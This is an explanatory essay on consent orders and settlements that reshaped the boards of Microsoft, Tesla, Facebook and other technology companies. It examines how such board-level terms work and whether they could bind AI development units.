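# Consent orders and settlements that changed the boards of technology companies, and whether they could bind AI units

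## What a consent order is and what gives it power over a board

A consent order is a binding order whose terms the company has agreed to, usually without admitting the allegations. When a court enters the order, lawyers call it a consent decree. Most such orders deal with conduct, requiring the company to stop a practice, pay a sum or file reports. A few also change who sits on the company's board of directors or how the board works. Since 2002, regulators, courts and shareholders have sought such board changes, by consent order or related means, at Microsoft, Tesla, Facebook (now Meta), Alphabet and OpenAI. Those cases are the precedents for putting similar terms on an AI unit, meaning a division or subsidiary that develops advanced AI inside a larger listed company, as Google DeepMind does within Alphabet.

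### The board and the people on it

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets senior pay and approves the largest decisions, while executives run the business day to day. Much of the board's detailed work happens in committees, which are small groups of directors with a written charter and a single subject such as audit or pay. A consent order can give a committee a defined membership, a right to certain documents and a duty to meet. Such terms are harder to write for a full board because its agenda covers the whole company.

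An independent director is a board member who is not an executive or employee and has no tie judged to impair independent judgment. Stock exchanges have their own tests of independence, and each order sets one too. The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which binds Facebook, leaves the judgment about ties to a committee of the board's own directors. A relationship disqualifies a director if, "in the opinion of the Independent Nominating Committee", it would interfere with independent judgment.

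Some companies have a controlling shareholder, a person with enough votes to decide most matters put to shareholders, often through a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. A founder with 13 of every 100 shares then casts 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%. That is enough to elect the board and, at most companies, to remove a director before the term is up. An independent director may therefore have to refuse a request from the founder while depending on the founder's votes to stay on the board.

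All directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. Because these duties are owed to the company and its shareholders, they give little help to a director who worries about a product that is lawful and profitable but bad for its users. A binding order changes this. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a director who knowingly lets the company break the law breaches the duty of loyalty, so complying with the order becomes part of the director's duty to the company.

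A fine leaves the board as it was. Shareholders bear the cost, and the executives who made the decision keep their posts. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was the largest the FTC had ever obtained, but it equaled only about a month of the company's revenue. Board-level terms affect later decisions by setting which directors hear of a problem, whether the chief executive also chairs the board, and who can refuse a proposal. When Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission over Musk's tweets, the agency's co-director of enforcement, Stephanie Avakian, said in the SEC (2018) announcement that the remedies were "specifically designed to address the misconduct at issue" through governance and oversight. However, a regulator cannot make committee members curious or brave, so a company may comply fully with such terms while the same person keeps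 making the decisions.

### Four routes to a board-level term

The most direct route is an agency order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, can open a case once its commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. According to the FTC (2025), a company that settles signs a consent agreement, admits no liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission then opens the agreement to public comment, normally for thirty days, and decides whether to make the order final. A judge need not be involved unless the company later breaches the order and the government sues for penalties.

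The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the securities markets, so its cases need a different violation, usually a misleading statement to investors or a failure of the controls meant to catch such statements. It can issue an order itself or sue in federal court. In the Tesla case it sued, so a judge had to approve the settlement and could punish a breach as contempt of court. The SEC can also collect a penalty for a first violation, and Tesla and Musk agreed to pay $20 million each.

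In an antitrust case, the Justice Department, a group of states or both together sue in federal court. The suit must rest on a violation of the competition statutes, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890. When the federal government settles, a 1974 statute known as the Tunney Act requires public notice, sixty days for comment and a judge's finding that the settlement serves the public interest. Breaching the order is contempt, though the parties can agree on steps that must come first. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) against Microsoft, to which the company consented without any admission, let only the federal government and nine states enforce its terms. They could inspect source code and interview staff, but for several provisions they had to give Microsoft a chance to cure a violation before going to court. Board-level terms usually come by consent,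 but the court imposed the one on Microsoft after contested hearings, in a companion judgment for the states that had refused to settle.

State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the states, enforce consumer-protection statutes much like the FTC's. When they allege a violation, they can settle for a judgment signed by a state judge or for a written assurance, which may not need a judge. They also supervise charities, and they can use that power without alleging a violation, because a nonprofit that wants to restructure may need the attorney general to approve the plan, or at least not to object, and the attorney general can attach conditions. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, accepted conditions on its board this way from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Breaching a court judgment is contempt, but if a company breaches an agreement that no court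 has entered as a judgment, the attorney general has to sue on the agreement or revive the objection it replaced.

The last route, the derivative suit, does not require a government agency. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, for breach of fiduciary duty, and any damages go to the company. Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must first ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be futile, for instance because half the directors face a serious threat of liability. Many suits fail at this step. A settlement needs a judge's approval after notice to the other shareholders, who may object. If the company later ignores the governance terms, a shareholder can return to court to enforce them, but no agency is responsible for checking compliance, so someone else has to notice the breach first.

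Suits over a board's failure to supervise go back to a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud over its payments to doctors and had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim weak and approved a settlement that brought the company no money. The settlement required, among other things, a new compliance committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year. Allen's opinion approving the settlement introduced the modern duty of board oversight, under which directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing such problems to their attention.

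The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either breach counts as disloyalty, which matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The standard is hard for plaintiffs to meet, and for years few claims survived a motion to dismiss. In 2019 the same court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after three people had died of listeria. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Directors of a company under a consent order are more exposed than Blue Bell's were, because they know of the order, can hardly call its subject peripheral, and receive reports that leave a record of what each of them knew.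 In 2025 Meta's directors settled a shareholder suit based in large part on the FTC's 2012 order against the company.

### How the FTC's leverage grows after a first case

Section 5 of the FTC Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. Under section 5(b), the Commission serves a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to cease and desist. A company normally owes no civil penalty the first time it deceives its users, however many it misled. Facebook, for example, paid nothing under its first order, in 2012, in which it promised not to misrepresent its privacy controls and to maintain a privacy programme.

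There are three exceptions. The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists rules that carry penalties without any earlier order, including rules on telemarketing, "Made in USA" labels and consumer reviews. The Commission can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the Commission has already found unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. After a final order, the Commission can seek compensation for consumers under section 19 of the Act if it can show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A misleading statement about how a product treats its users will often fall outside all three exceptions.

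For years the Commission got around this problem by using section 13(b), which lets it seek an injunction directly from a federal court, without an administrative case. Lower courts also let it collect restitution in these suits, and this became its main way to get money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The U.S. Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) ended the practice. A trial court had ordered Scott Tucker, who ran payday-lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion, and the justices unanimously reversed. They reasoned that an injunction concerns future conduct, and that Congress was unlikely to have put conditions on monetary relief in section 19 if the Commission could already get the same money under section 13(b) without them. The Commission may still seek a permanent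 injunction under section 13(b), and a company may still agree to board terms to settle such a suit, but the Commission has less to offer in return now that it can no longer get restitution there.

Under section 5(l), the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty for each violation of a final order, and the court may also grant "mandatory injunctions" and other equitable relief. The statute still lists the original maximum penalty of $10,000, but inflation adjustments have raised it to $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The maximum stayed the same in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled that year's adjustment. A government shutdown had prevented the publication of a consumer price index for October 2025, as the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary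 Penalties* (2026) explains.

The maximum penalty per violation matters much less than how violations are counted. In the United States' *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019), which asked a judge to approve the Facebook settlement, government lawyers counted about 900 million views of pages with allegedly deceptive privacy statements and treated each view as a violation of the 2012 order. The $5 billion penalty therefore came to $5.56 a violation. They compared this with $2.54 in a contested case against Dish Network and about ten cents in an older one against Reader's Digest, comparisons that suited a party seeking approval. At today's maximum, the same 900 million views would cost almost $48 trillion. No court would award that, so the statutory maximum can have done little to determine the size of the penalty, and the parties were bargaining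 over what a judge might plausibly do.

Violations of board terms add up more slowly. If a company leaves a required committee seat empty, section 5(l) treats each day of the continuing failure as a separate offence. At one violation a day, a full year would cost at most $19.4 million, which a very large technology company could pay indefinitely. A board term gets its force from the injunction a court can add and from any promises to users in the same order, which a company can breach millions of times. A drafter who included only governance terms would give up most of the potential penalties.

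Under section 5(b), the Commission may reopen and alter a final order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, when it considers that changed conditions of fact or law require it, or "if the public interest shall so require". The Commission first issues a show-cause order, which formally demands that the company explain why the existing order should not change. The company can contest the change before the Commission and then has sixty days to seek review in a federal court of appeals. Facebook waived its rights under this procedure as part of the 2019 settlement, so the Commission could replace the 2012 order with one that included a board committee on privacy without having to defend that choice against the company. Two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented. A company that satisfactorily shows that conditions have changed can also use section 5(b) to have the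 Commission reconsider any term, and the Commission must decide within 120 days of the request.

This is why the strongest FTC terms tend to come with a second case. The difference is only in bargaining power. A company could agree to a new board committee in its first settlement, but it has little reason to when the alternative carries no penalty.

### Why consent matters

American corporate law leaves the make-up of a board largely to shareholders, and a judge who finds that a company deceived its users has no obvious authority to change it. The company's consent removes much of this difficulty. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (better known as Local No. 93), comes from employment law. Minority firefighters had sued Cleveland for discrimination, and the city settled by a consent decree that reserved a share of promotions for minority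 candidates, including people who had not themselves suffered discrimination. The firefighters' union argued that because the Civil Rights Act would not have allowed a court to order this after trial, no court could enter it by consent.

The justices rejected the argument without deciding what a court could have ordered after a trial. They held that the duties in a consent decree arise from the parties' agreement, not from the statute behind the complaint. A court may therefore enter a decree that gives broader relief than it could have awarded after a trial.

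Under the same opinion, a consent decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, come within the general scope of the case in the pleadings, and further the objectives of the law on which the complaint rests. It may not conflict with that law or impose duties on anyone who has not agreed to it.

Under the requirement about pleadings, a drafter has to make sure that the complaint supports the board term. Allegations about misleading privacy settings support a privacy committee well but would support a product safety committee rather badly, so a regulator who wants a product safety committee should plead facts about safety.

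The rule that a consent order cannot impose duties on third parties matters most at a company with a controlling shareholder. If only the company signs, the shareholder has promised nothing. Court orders do bind officers and others who knowingly help a company break them. The Microsoft judgment, for example, covers persons "in active concert or participation" with the company. That may stop a controlling founder from helping with a breach, but it is a weak basis for requiring the founder to vote for a particular director or not to remove one. Either the shareholder must sign too, or the company must change its charter so that the shareholder's votes alone are not enough to elect or remove directors.

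Parties can agree to terms broader than the underlying statute permits when they sign a decree, but such terms are hard to add afterwards. In Local No. 93, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge who modifies a decree over a party's objection may not go beyond what the statute permits. If Congress later changes the law so that a term conflicts with it, the judge must be free to modify the term even if one party wants to keep it. The Court also repeated a warning from *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971) that a decree has no purpose of its own, only as much of each side's purpose as that side had the strength and skill to get written down. An agency therefore cannot expect a judge to read in a term it forgot to request.

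Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the opinion, stressed that the holding was narrow. It concerned court decrees and one section of one statute. An FTC order issued without a judge rests on agreement in much the same way. In practice, it holds mainly because the company, which has the best reason to challenge the order, has waived judicial review.

### What a judge checks before approving

When a government settlement does go to a judge, the review is light. According to the United States brief in the Facebook case, a judge in Washington, D.C. need not decide whether the company broke the law, only whether the settlement is fair overall and consistent with the public interest. Under the appeals court's 2004 ruling on the Microsoft settlement, the judge may not reject a decree merely because the government could have negotiated a tougher one.

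The federal appeals court in New York went further in 2014. It held that Judge Jed Rakoff had abused his discretion by refusing to approve a settlement between the SEC and Citigroup on the ground that the parties had not given him enough evidence to assess it. According to a summary on JD Supra, a judge should ask whether the decree is legal, whether its terms and means of enforcement are clear, whether it resolves the actual claims in the complaint, and whether it is tainted by collusion or corruption. The decree must also not harm the public interest. If the record gives no substantial basis for finding a defect, the judge has to enter the order, according to another note on JD Supra. The appeals court dropped any test of "adequacy" because that test belongs to class actions, where a settlement extinguishes the claims of people who did not negotiate it. Rakoff (2014), in *SEC v. Citigroup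 Global Markets Inc*, opened with "They who must be obeyed have spoken" and complied with the ruling.

Facebook's settlement shows how far this deference goes. Judge Timothy Kelly called the alleged conduct "stunning" and "underhanded" and wrote that the court "might well have fashioned different remedies", according to EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020). He still approved the deal, nine months after the government filed it and over the opposition of EPIC, a privacy group. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, Kelly wrote that the objectors' concerns were "largely for Congress". He also warned that the court "may not apply quite the same deference" if the FTC came back with further violations.

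So nobody in this process tests whether an order's terms about the board will work. The only design flaw a judge is asked to look for is vagueness, which is a reason to define a committee's powers and duties precisely. Judges examine derivative settlements more closely, because the shareholder's lawyers usually collect a fee from the deal and may accept cosmetic reforms to earn it. In these cases, the judge weighs what the company receives against the value of the claims it gives up.

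All four routes have led to settlements or orders that reached a technology company's board:

| Date | Company | Route | Board-level change or claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | Microsoft | Antitrust judgment, for the states that did not settle | Compliance committee of outside directors |
| September 2018 | Tesla | SEC suit, settled by consent decree | Independent chair, two new independent directors, new committee |
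| April 2020 | Facebook | FTC order, after breach of an earlier one | Privacy committee and independent nominating committee |
| September 2020 | Alphabet | Derivative suit | Closer board oversight of workplace misconduct, with an advisory council |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Derivative suit | Separate board committee for risk and compliance |
| July 2025 | Meta | Derivative suit, settled during trial | Claims that directors had failed to oversee privacy |
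| October 2025 | OpenAI | Agreements with two state attorneys general | Safety committee of the nonprofit's board, with power to halt a release |

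## Adding independent directors by order: Microsoft in 2002 and Tesla in 2018

An order that gives independent directors a job can let the company use directors already on its board or require it to recruit new ones. Sitting directors know the business and can start at once. New directors have no past decisions to defend, but they take months to find and longer to become useful. Microsoft chose its committee from its sitting directors in 2002, and Tesla chose the two new directors it had to add to its board in 2018.

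### Three judgments against Microsoft

In 2000 a federal judge ordered that Microsoft be split in two for breaking antitrust law. An appeals court threw out the break-up and much of the ruling behind it, but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. The federal government and nine states then settled. Nine other states and the District of Columbia wanted a tougher remedy, so a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, held a 32-day hearing and wrote the judgment in their case herself.

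Kollar-Kotelly entered three judgments in November 2002. The judgment for the states that had refused to settle came on November 1, and two consent judgments, one for the federal government and one for the settling states, followed on November 12. All three set nearly the same rules for Microsoft's conduct but differed in how the company would be supervised. The November 1 judgment required a committee of Microsoft's board, while the consent judgments set up a technical committee of three outside software experts.

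The states that did not settle had asked for a special master, a person who would oversee compliance on the court's behalf, and had opposed a technical committee. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2002), Kollar-Kotelly expressed serious doubts that a special master would be lawful or workable, and declined to force a technical committee on states that did not want one. That left the states to monitor Microsoft on their own, with help from a compliance officer inside the company. She also said she would hold the directors, particularly those who had testified before her, responsible for carrying out every provision.

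### What the board committee did

The judgment gave Microsoft 30 days to form a committee of at least three directors who were not current or former employees. Bekker (2002) reported in *Microsoft Board Creates Antitrust Compliance Committee* that the board did so in a week. According to Microsoft (2002), James Cash, a Harvard Business School professor, chaired the committee, and the other members were Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive of Merck, and Ann McLaughlin Korologos, a former U.S. secretary of labor.

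CRN's *Members Of Microsoft Antitrust Compliance Committee Appointed* reports that the three joined the board between January 2000 and June 2001. None was a director when the governments sued in May 1998, so they had little reason to defend the conduct in the complaint. Microsoft deserves some credit for that, since the judgment did not require it. The court's test was based only on employment. It excluded Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer and Jon Shirley, a former president of the company, but would have allowed David Marquardt, a venture capitalist who had invested in Microsoft early and had been on its board since 1981.

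Competitors objected to using Microsoft's own directors at all. Sun Microsystems complained in a statement quoted by CRN that the directors would be "the first line of compliance enforcement". Hillard Sterling, an antitrust lawyer, told CRN that the judge had replaced the technical committee with one that had even less incentive to act against Microsoft's interests. Sterling thought the judge had accepted this conflict of interest because she expected the states to report violations and the court to enforce the judgment.

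The committee's clearest power was over the compliance officer, whom it hired. The officer reported to both the committee and Ballmer, then the chief executive, and Ballmer could not dismiss the officer without the committee's agreement. The directors on the committee had no such protection, since under the board's resolution they served until the board named successors. The board also filled any vacancy from its own members.

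Most of what is public about the committee's work comes from Microsoft's part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2003). In March 2003 the committee chose Odell Guyton, a former federal prosecutor who was already Microsoft's director of compliance. By July it had met five times, most recently for a day-long briefing. It heard from Guyton, the general counsel and other managers about training, complaints and the company's responses. It could order further inquiries, but Microsoft did not mention any. This record suggests that the committee was functioning, but it does not show that the committee ever changed a decision, and the committee's information came from Microsoft employees.

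### The technical committee and the failure it was watching

The technical committee had better access to the company, and its members had different loyalties. Under the consent judgment from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiffs picked one member, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. Each side could object to the other's choice only if the person did not meet the eligibility rules. Unless both sides agreed to an exception, a member could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and could not work for either for two years after leaving. Microsoft paid the members and gave them an office on its campus, but the plaintiffs approved their terms of service. The members could question Microsoft staff, copy documents and study the Windows source code.

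Members served 30-month terms, and Microsoft could replace the member it had chosen only at the end of a term. If the federal government decided that a member was not doing the job, whoever had chosen that member chose the replacement. The U.S. Department of Justice's index of filings lists the members as Harry Saal, Franklin Fite and Edward Stritter, and all three were put forward for a second term in 2005. The judge in the Google search case ordered a similar technical committee in 2025.

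In exchange for this access, the plaintiffs agreed that the committee's members could not speak publicly or testify about their work, and that the plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding. Microsoft's engineers could therefore talk to the committee without giving the government evidence for its case, but if talks failed, the plaintiffs would have had to prove the violation again from other evidence.

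Microsoft's main failure involved communications protocols, the rules Windows computers follow to exchange data with servers. All three judgments required Microsoft to license these protocols on reasonable terms, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. Kollar-Kotelly considered this the most forward-looking part of the remedy. The first licensing terms put companies off, since they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement just to read the licence. The government also objected to the royalties.

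The plaintiffs discovered these problems by asking companies about them. According to the 2003 status report, the Justice Department alone contacted almost 100. It had also received 194 complaints since January 2002, of which 18 raised specific compliance issues, most of them about the licences. Microsoft's complaints website, launched in December 2002, had received 17 submissions, and by the company's count only one directly concerned its obligations. The two channels covered different periods, but companies with serious complaints evidently preferred to take them to the government. A board committee that relies on the company's complaints channel may therefore miss most of the complaints it needs to hear.

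Microsoft rewrote the licences under pressure from the plaintiffs, but the technical documentation that licensees needed was harder to fix. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006), the government and Microsoft asked to extend the licensing terms by two years, to November 2009. Microsoft also agreed not to oppose a further three years if the plaintiffs wanted them. The board committee was nearly four years old by then, but the parties still named the executive whose staff had to rewrite the documents, senior vice president Robert Muglia. He had to stay in charge of that work and be available to update the judge.

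The rest of the judgments would have lapsed in November 2007. A group of states asked to extend them to 2012, and both Microsoft and the federal government opposed the request. Kollar-Kotelly extended them to November 2009 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008). She wrote that more than five years after the judgments, the documentation was still not available in "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable form". She did not find a violation, and nobody had asked her to, because the parties had negotiated a solution to each problem as it arose. She also said the extension was not a sanction. The parties agreed to a further extension in April 2009, and the judgments expired in May 2011, after eight and a half years instead of five.

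According to the 2003 status report and the 2006 motion, the plaintiffs found the problems with the documentation and sought more time. Neither document credits the board committee with any part in this. The committee may have pressed management in private, since its minutes went to the board and not to the public. It would also be unfair to blame the committee for a project that a large team of engineers failed to get right for years. Directors who meet every month or two are poorly placed to judge whether thousands of pages of technical material are usable.

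### Tesla's new directors

On August 7, 2018, Elon Musk, then Tesla's chairman as well as its CEO, tweeted that he could take the company private at $420 a share, that he had secured the funding, and that only a shareholder vote remained uncertain. Tesla's share price rose more than 6%. The SEC charged Musk with fraud, alleging that he had not discussed specific terms, including the price, with any potential investor. It separately charged Tesla, which had told investors in 2013 to follow Musk's account for company news but had no system for checking what he posted. The charge against Tesla gave the SEC a natural basis to seek changes to the board. Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each.

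Under the SEC's *Consent Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2018), Tesla had to replace Musk as chairman with an independent director within 45 days. It could not reappoint him for at least three years, and could do so after that only with a majority vote of shareholders. Within 90 days it had to add two independent directors and create a permanent committee of independent directors only. The committee would oversee the settlement, the controls on executives' public statements, and personnel problems or conflicts of interest involving senior management. Tesla also had to have an experienced securities lawyer review executives' social-media posts. It had to approve in advance anything Musk wrote that could reasonably contain information important to shareholders. Judge Alison Nathan entered the judgment on October 16, according to NYU's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Tesla, Inc* (2018).

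The judgment does not define "independent". It comes closest in a clause that let the new chairman count as one of the two new directors only if he or she came from outside Tesla, its affiliates and Musk's affiliates. In November Tesla appointed Robyn Denholm, a director since 2014, as chair, so it still had to add two directors. It added Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, an executive at Walgreens, on December 28, the last day allowed.

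Two months before his appointment, Ellison told Oracle's investors that he and Musk were very close friends. He had also bought three million Tesla shares that year, worth about $1 billion. Neither fact disqualified him under the rules of Nasdaq, where Tesla's shares trade, which exclude employees, close relatives of executives and people whose firms do substantial business with the company, and leave other relationships to the board's judgment. Owning shares can even be an advantage, because a large shareholder loses money when a careless tweet damages the company. The friendship is harder to defend, because Ellison was appointed after an order about supervising Musk. Delaware judges consider close friendship when they decide whether a director can fairly consider suing a colleague, so the SEC could have used a stricter test in 2018. In 2022, while still a Tesla director, Ellison committed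 $1 billion to Musk's purchase of Twitter.

Ellison's appointment probably complied with the wording of the order, and the SEC did not publicly object. Its staff had the right to approve the new committee's charter and members, but not the two new directors. They could therefore have kept him off the committee but not off the board. To prevent such an appointment, a drafter has to name the person from whom directors must be independent and list the ties that disqualify a candidate, including friendship and shared investments.

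### Musk's tweets after the settlement

On February 19, 2019, Musk tweeted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. The company's guidance was 360,000 to 400,000 deliveries, and he corrected himself a few hours later. The SEC asked for proof that Tesla was checking his posts. It learned that the company's lawyer had not pre-approved any of his tweets about Tesla since the policy took effect in December (The Verge, 2019). The agency asked Judge Nathan to hold Musk in contempt.

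The wording of the 2018 judgment made this case hard to win. It required approval for posts that "contain, or reasonably could contain" material information, but left Tesla to define which posts qualified and how to identify them. In practice Musk decided for himself before posting, and he argued that the production figure was not new. Nathan told both sides to negotiate. In April they agreed on a list of topics that always needed approval, such as production figures, Tesla's finances, possible mergers and Musk's own trades in Tesla shares. Fortune (2019) found no new fine or other control on Musk in the court papers, and quoted an analyst who called the deal "a clear win" for him.

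The list was an improvement because the SEC could check a tweet against it without arguing about what investors would consider important. But it did not make Tesla enforce the policy. In letters made public in 2021, SEC staff told the company that Musk had twice posted on listed topics without approval, once about solar-roof production and once to say that the share price was too high. The staff accused Tesla of abdicating its duties under the order. Tesla's lawyers answered that neither post needed approval, and the SEC did not go back to court. The committee of independent directors was responsible for overseeing the policy throughout the dispute.

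In November 2021 Musk polled his followers on whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC issued a subpoena to find out whether anyone had approved the tweet. Musk asked the court to block the subpoena and end the whole decree. He said that the SEC had coerced him into signing the decree and was using it to harass him, and that the decree violated his right to free speech. Judge Lewis Liman refused in April 2022 (The Verge), and a federal appeals court agreed with him in May 2023. The appeals court counted "just three inquiries into Musk's tweets since 2018" (Fortune, 2023) and found that each of the tweets had plausibly broken the decree. People who settle may give up rights they could have asserted at trial, and the court saw no reason to release Musk just because he had changed his mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2024 (Journal-News).

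The decree has no general end date, and public reports to December 2026 mention no ruling that ended it. A separate settlement in 2026 between the SEC and a trust of Musk's concerned the late disclosure of his Twitter shares in 2022. In May the agency added the trust as a defendant and moved to drop its claims against Musk himself. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved that deal in July, but noted how "dramatically" the agency's course had changed, according to Fortune (2026).

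### How the two orders compare

| | Microsoft's board committee | Microsoft's technical committee | Tesla's new directors and committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The board | Plaintiffs one, Microsoft one, and those two the third | Tesla, with SEC staff approving the committee's members |
| Test of independence | Never a Microsoft employee | No conflict of interest, and no recent job at Microsoft or a competitor | Not defined |
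| Removal | The board could replace members | Fixed terms of 30 months | No restriction |
| Main power | Hiring the compliance officer and vetoing dismissal | Inspecting source code and documents and interviewing staff | Overseeing controls on executives' statements |
| Duration | Five years, extended to eight and a half | The same | Permanent committee, but no minimum term for the new directors |

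Neither order protected the independent directors' seats. The FTC tried to protect such seats in its 2020 order against Facebook. Tesla did not have to keep its two new directors for any set period or replace them when they left, and Ellison stepped down in 2022. The ban on Musk's return as chairman was the only Tesla term that took no judgment to apply, and Tesla complied. Denholm still held the chair in late 2025, four years after the ban could have ended. But Musk remained chief executive and the largest shareholder, and the new chair had no stated power over his posts.

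The orders also differ in how many parties could enforce them. Only the SEC can enforce the Tesla decree, and it did not return to court after 2019 to punish a breach, although it defended the decree when Musk attacked it. Microsoft faced several plaintiffs with their own judgments, so a group of states could seek an extension in 2007 and win it over the federal government's opposition. If an order is meant to outlast the officials who negotiated it, a second enforcer with its own right to go to court is likely to help more than a committee described as permanent.

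## Protecting directors from a controlling shareholder: the Facebook privacy committee

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, runs it as chief executive, chairs its board and holds most of its votes. A director who objects to one of his plans therefore depends on him to stay on the board. The FTC tried to weaken that dependence in its 2020 order against Facebook. Facebook had to add a clause to its charter under which Zuckerberg's votes alone are not enough to remove a member of the board's privacy committee for doing the committee's work. In its summary of the settlement, the law firm Kelley Drye (2019) called the clause unique.

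### How Facebook broke its 2012 order

The FTC's first case against Facebook had eight counts. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) describes the main ones. Facebook had made public some information that users may have marked as private, such as their friend lists. It had told users that apps would see only the data they needed, when the apps could see nearly everything. It had also promised not to share personal information with advertisers, and then shared it. The 2012 order settling the case required Facebook to stop such misstatements, run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to check it every two years.

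The government's 2019 complaint alleged that the violations started almost immediately. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) summarises the allegations. Users could limit a post to their friends, but the apps those friends used could still collect it. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access, but it let some developers keep it for at least another year, and a few favoured ones kept it into 2018. One of the developers that kept access later harvested data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The FTC opened its investigation when the press reported this in March 2018. The government also alleged that Facebook considered how much money a developer brought in before deciding whether to punish it for misusing data.

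Judge Timothy Kelly wrote that the allegations suggested "grossly insufficient transparency and accountability" in how Facebook's executives made privacy decisions. Allegations that broad gave the FTC grounds to seek changes to the board. Chopra, who voted against the settlement, agreed that repeated lawbreaking is a sign of failed governance, and asked where the board's audit committee had been.

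### From settlement to order

The FTC announced the settlement on July 24, 2019. Its three Republican commissioners had voted for it and its two Democrats against, according to TechFreedom, a think tank. A civil penalty requires a court, so the Justice Department filed the case in Washington, D.C., where Judge Kelly approved the settlement on April 23, 2020. Four days later the Commission issued its own order, which replaced the 2012 one and contains the terms on the board. That order lasts for 20 years, and a new complaint in federal court alleging a violation would restart the 20-year term.

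Outside groups asked Kelly to reject the deal. EPIC argued that the penalty was too low and that Facebook should have had to undo its purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram. Public Citizen and three other groups objected to the government's release of all claims that Facebook had broken the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, and of any other consumer-protection claims the government knew of. Government lawyers answered that they knew of no further violations.

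Despite his doubts, Kelly found that the settlement cleared "the modest bar of reasonableness". He reasoned that the release took nothing from the objectors because they had no right to enforce the FTC Act or the order. He listed the new privacy committee, "whose members enjoy significant removal protections", among the points in the settlement's favour. He did not discuss how well those protections would work against a shareholder with most of the votes, and his standard of review did not require him to.

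### What Part X of the order requires

The terms on the board are in Part X of the FTC order, which has four clauses.

Clause A gave Facebook 120 days, until late August 2020, to create an Independent Privacy Committee or to amend an existing committee's charter to give it the same role. The committee must hold at least four regular meetings a year. Every quarter, management must brief it on the privacy programme, compliance with the order and material risks to users' data. It also meets the assessor without management present. Every member must be an independent director who can understand compliance programmes and "read and understand data protection and privacy policies", and who has whatever other experience the work reasonably needs. Almost any board candidate would meet the reading requirement, so the strictness of the test depends on how seriously the people applying it take the experience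 requirement.

Clause B gives that job to another committee of independent directors, the Independent Nominating Committee, which Facebook had to set up by the same deadline. The board cannot appoint or nominate any director whom this committee has not recommended. It also needs the committee's recommendation to add a director to the privacy committee or remove one. The nominating committee decides who counts as independent and who meets the experience requirement.

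Clause C gave Facebook 180 days, until late October 2020, to amend its certificate of incorporation, the charter that sets its shareholders' rights. If a lawsuit blocked the amendment, the company got more time as long as it fought the suit in good faith. In certain circumstances, the amendment requires a two-thirds vote to remove a privacy committee member. The company may not alter the amendment while the order lasts.

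Zuckerberg was not a respondent, but the charter amendment binds him because a charter applies to every shareholder. He cannot repeal the amendment by himself, because in Delaware the board has to propose a charter amendment first, and the order forbids the company to make the change. Most terms of the order can be enforced only by the government, but a director whom shareholders removed by too small a margin could ask a Delaware court to declare the removal invalid without waiting for the FTC to act.

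Under Clause D, the order does not change the fiduciary duties of Facebook's directors, so members of the privacy committee owe no such duties to users. This probably made members easier to recruit, since users cannot sue them for failing to protect privacy.

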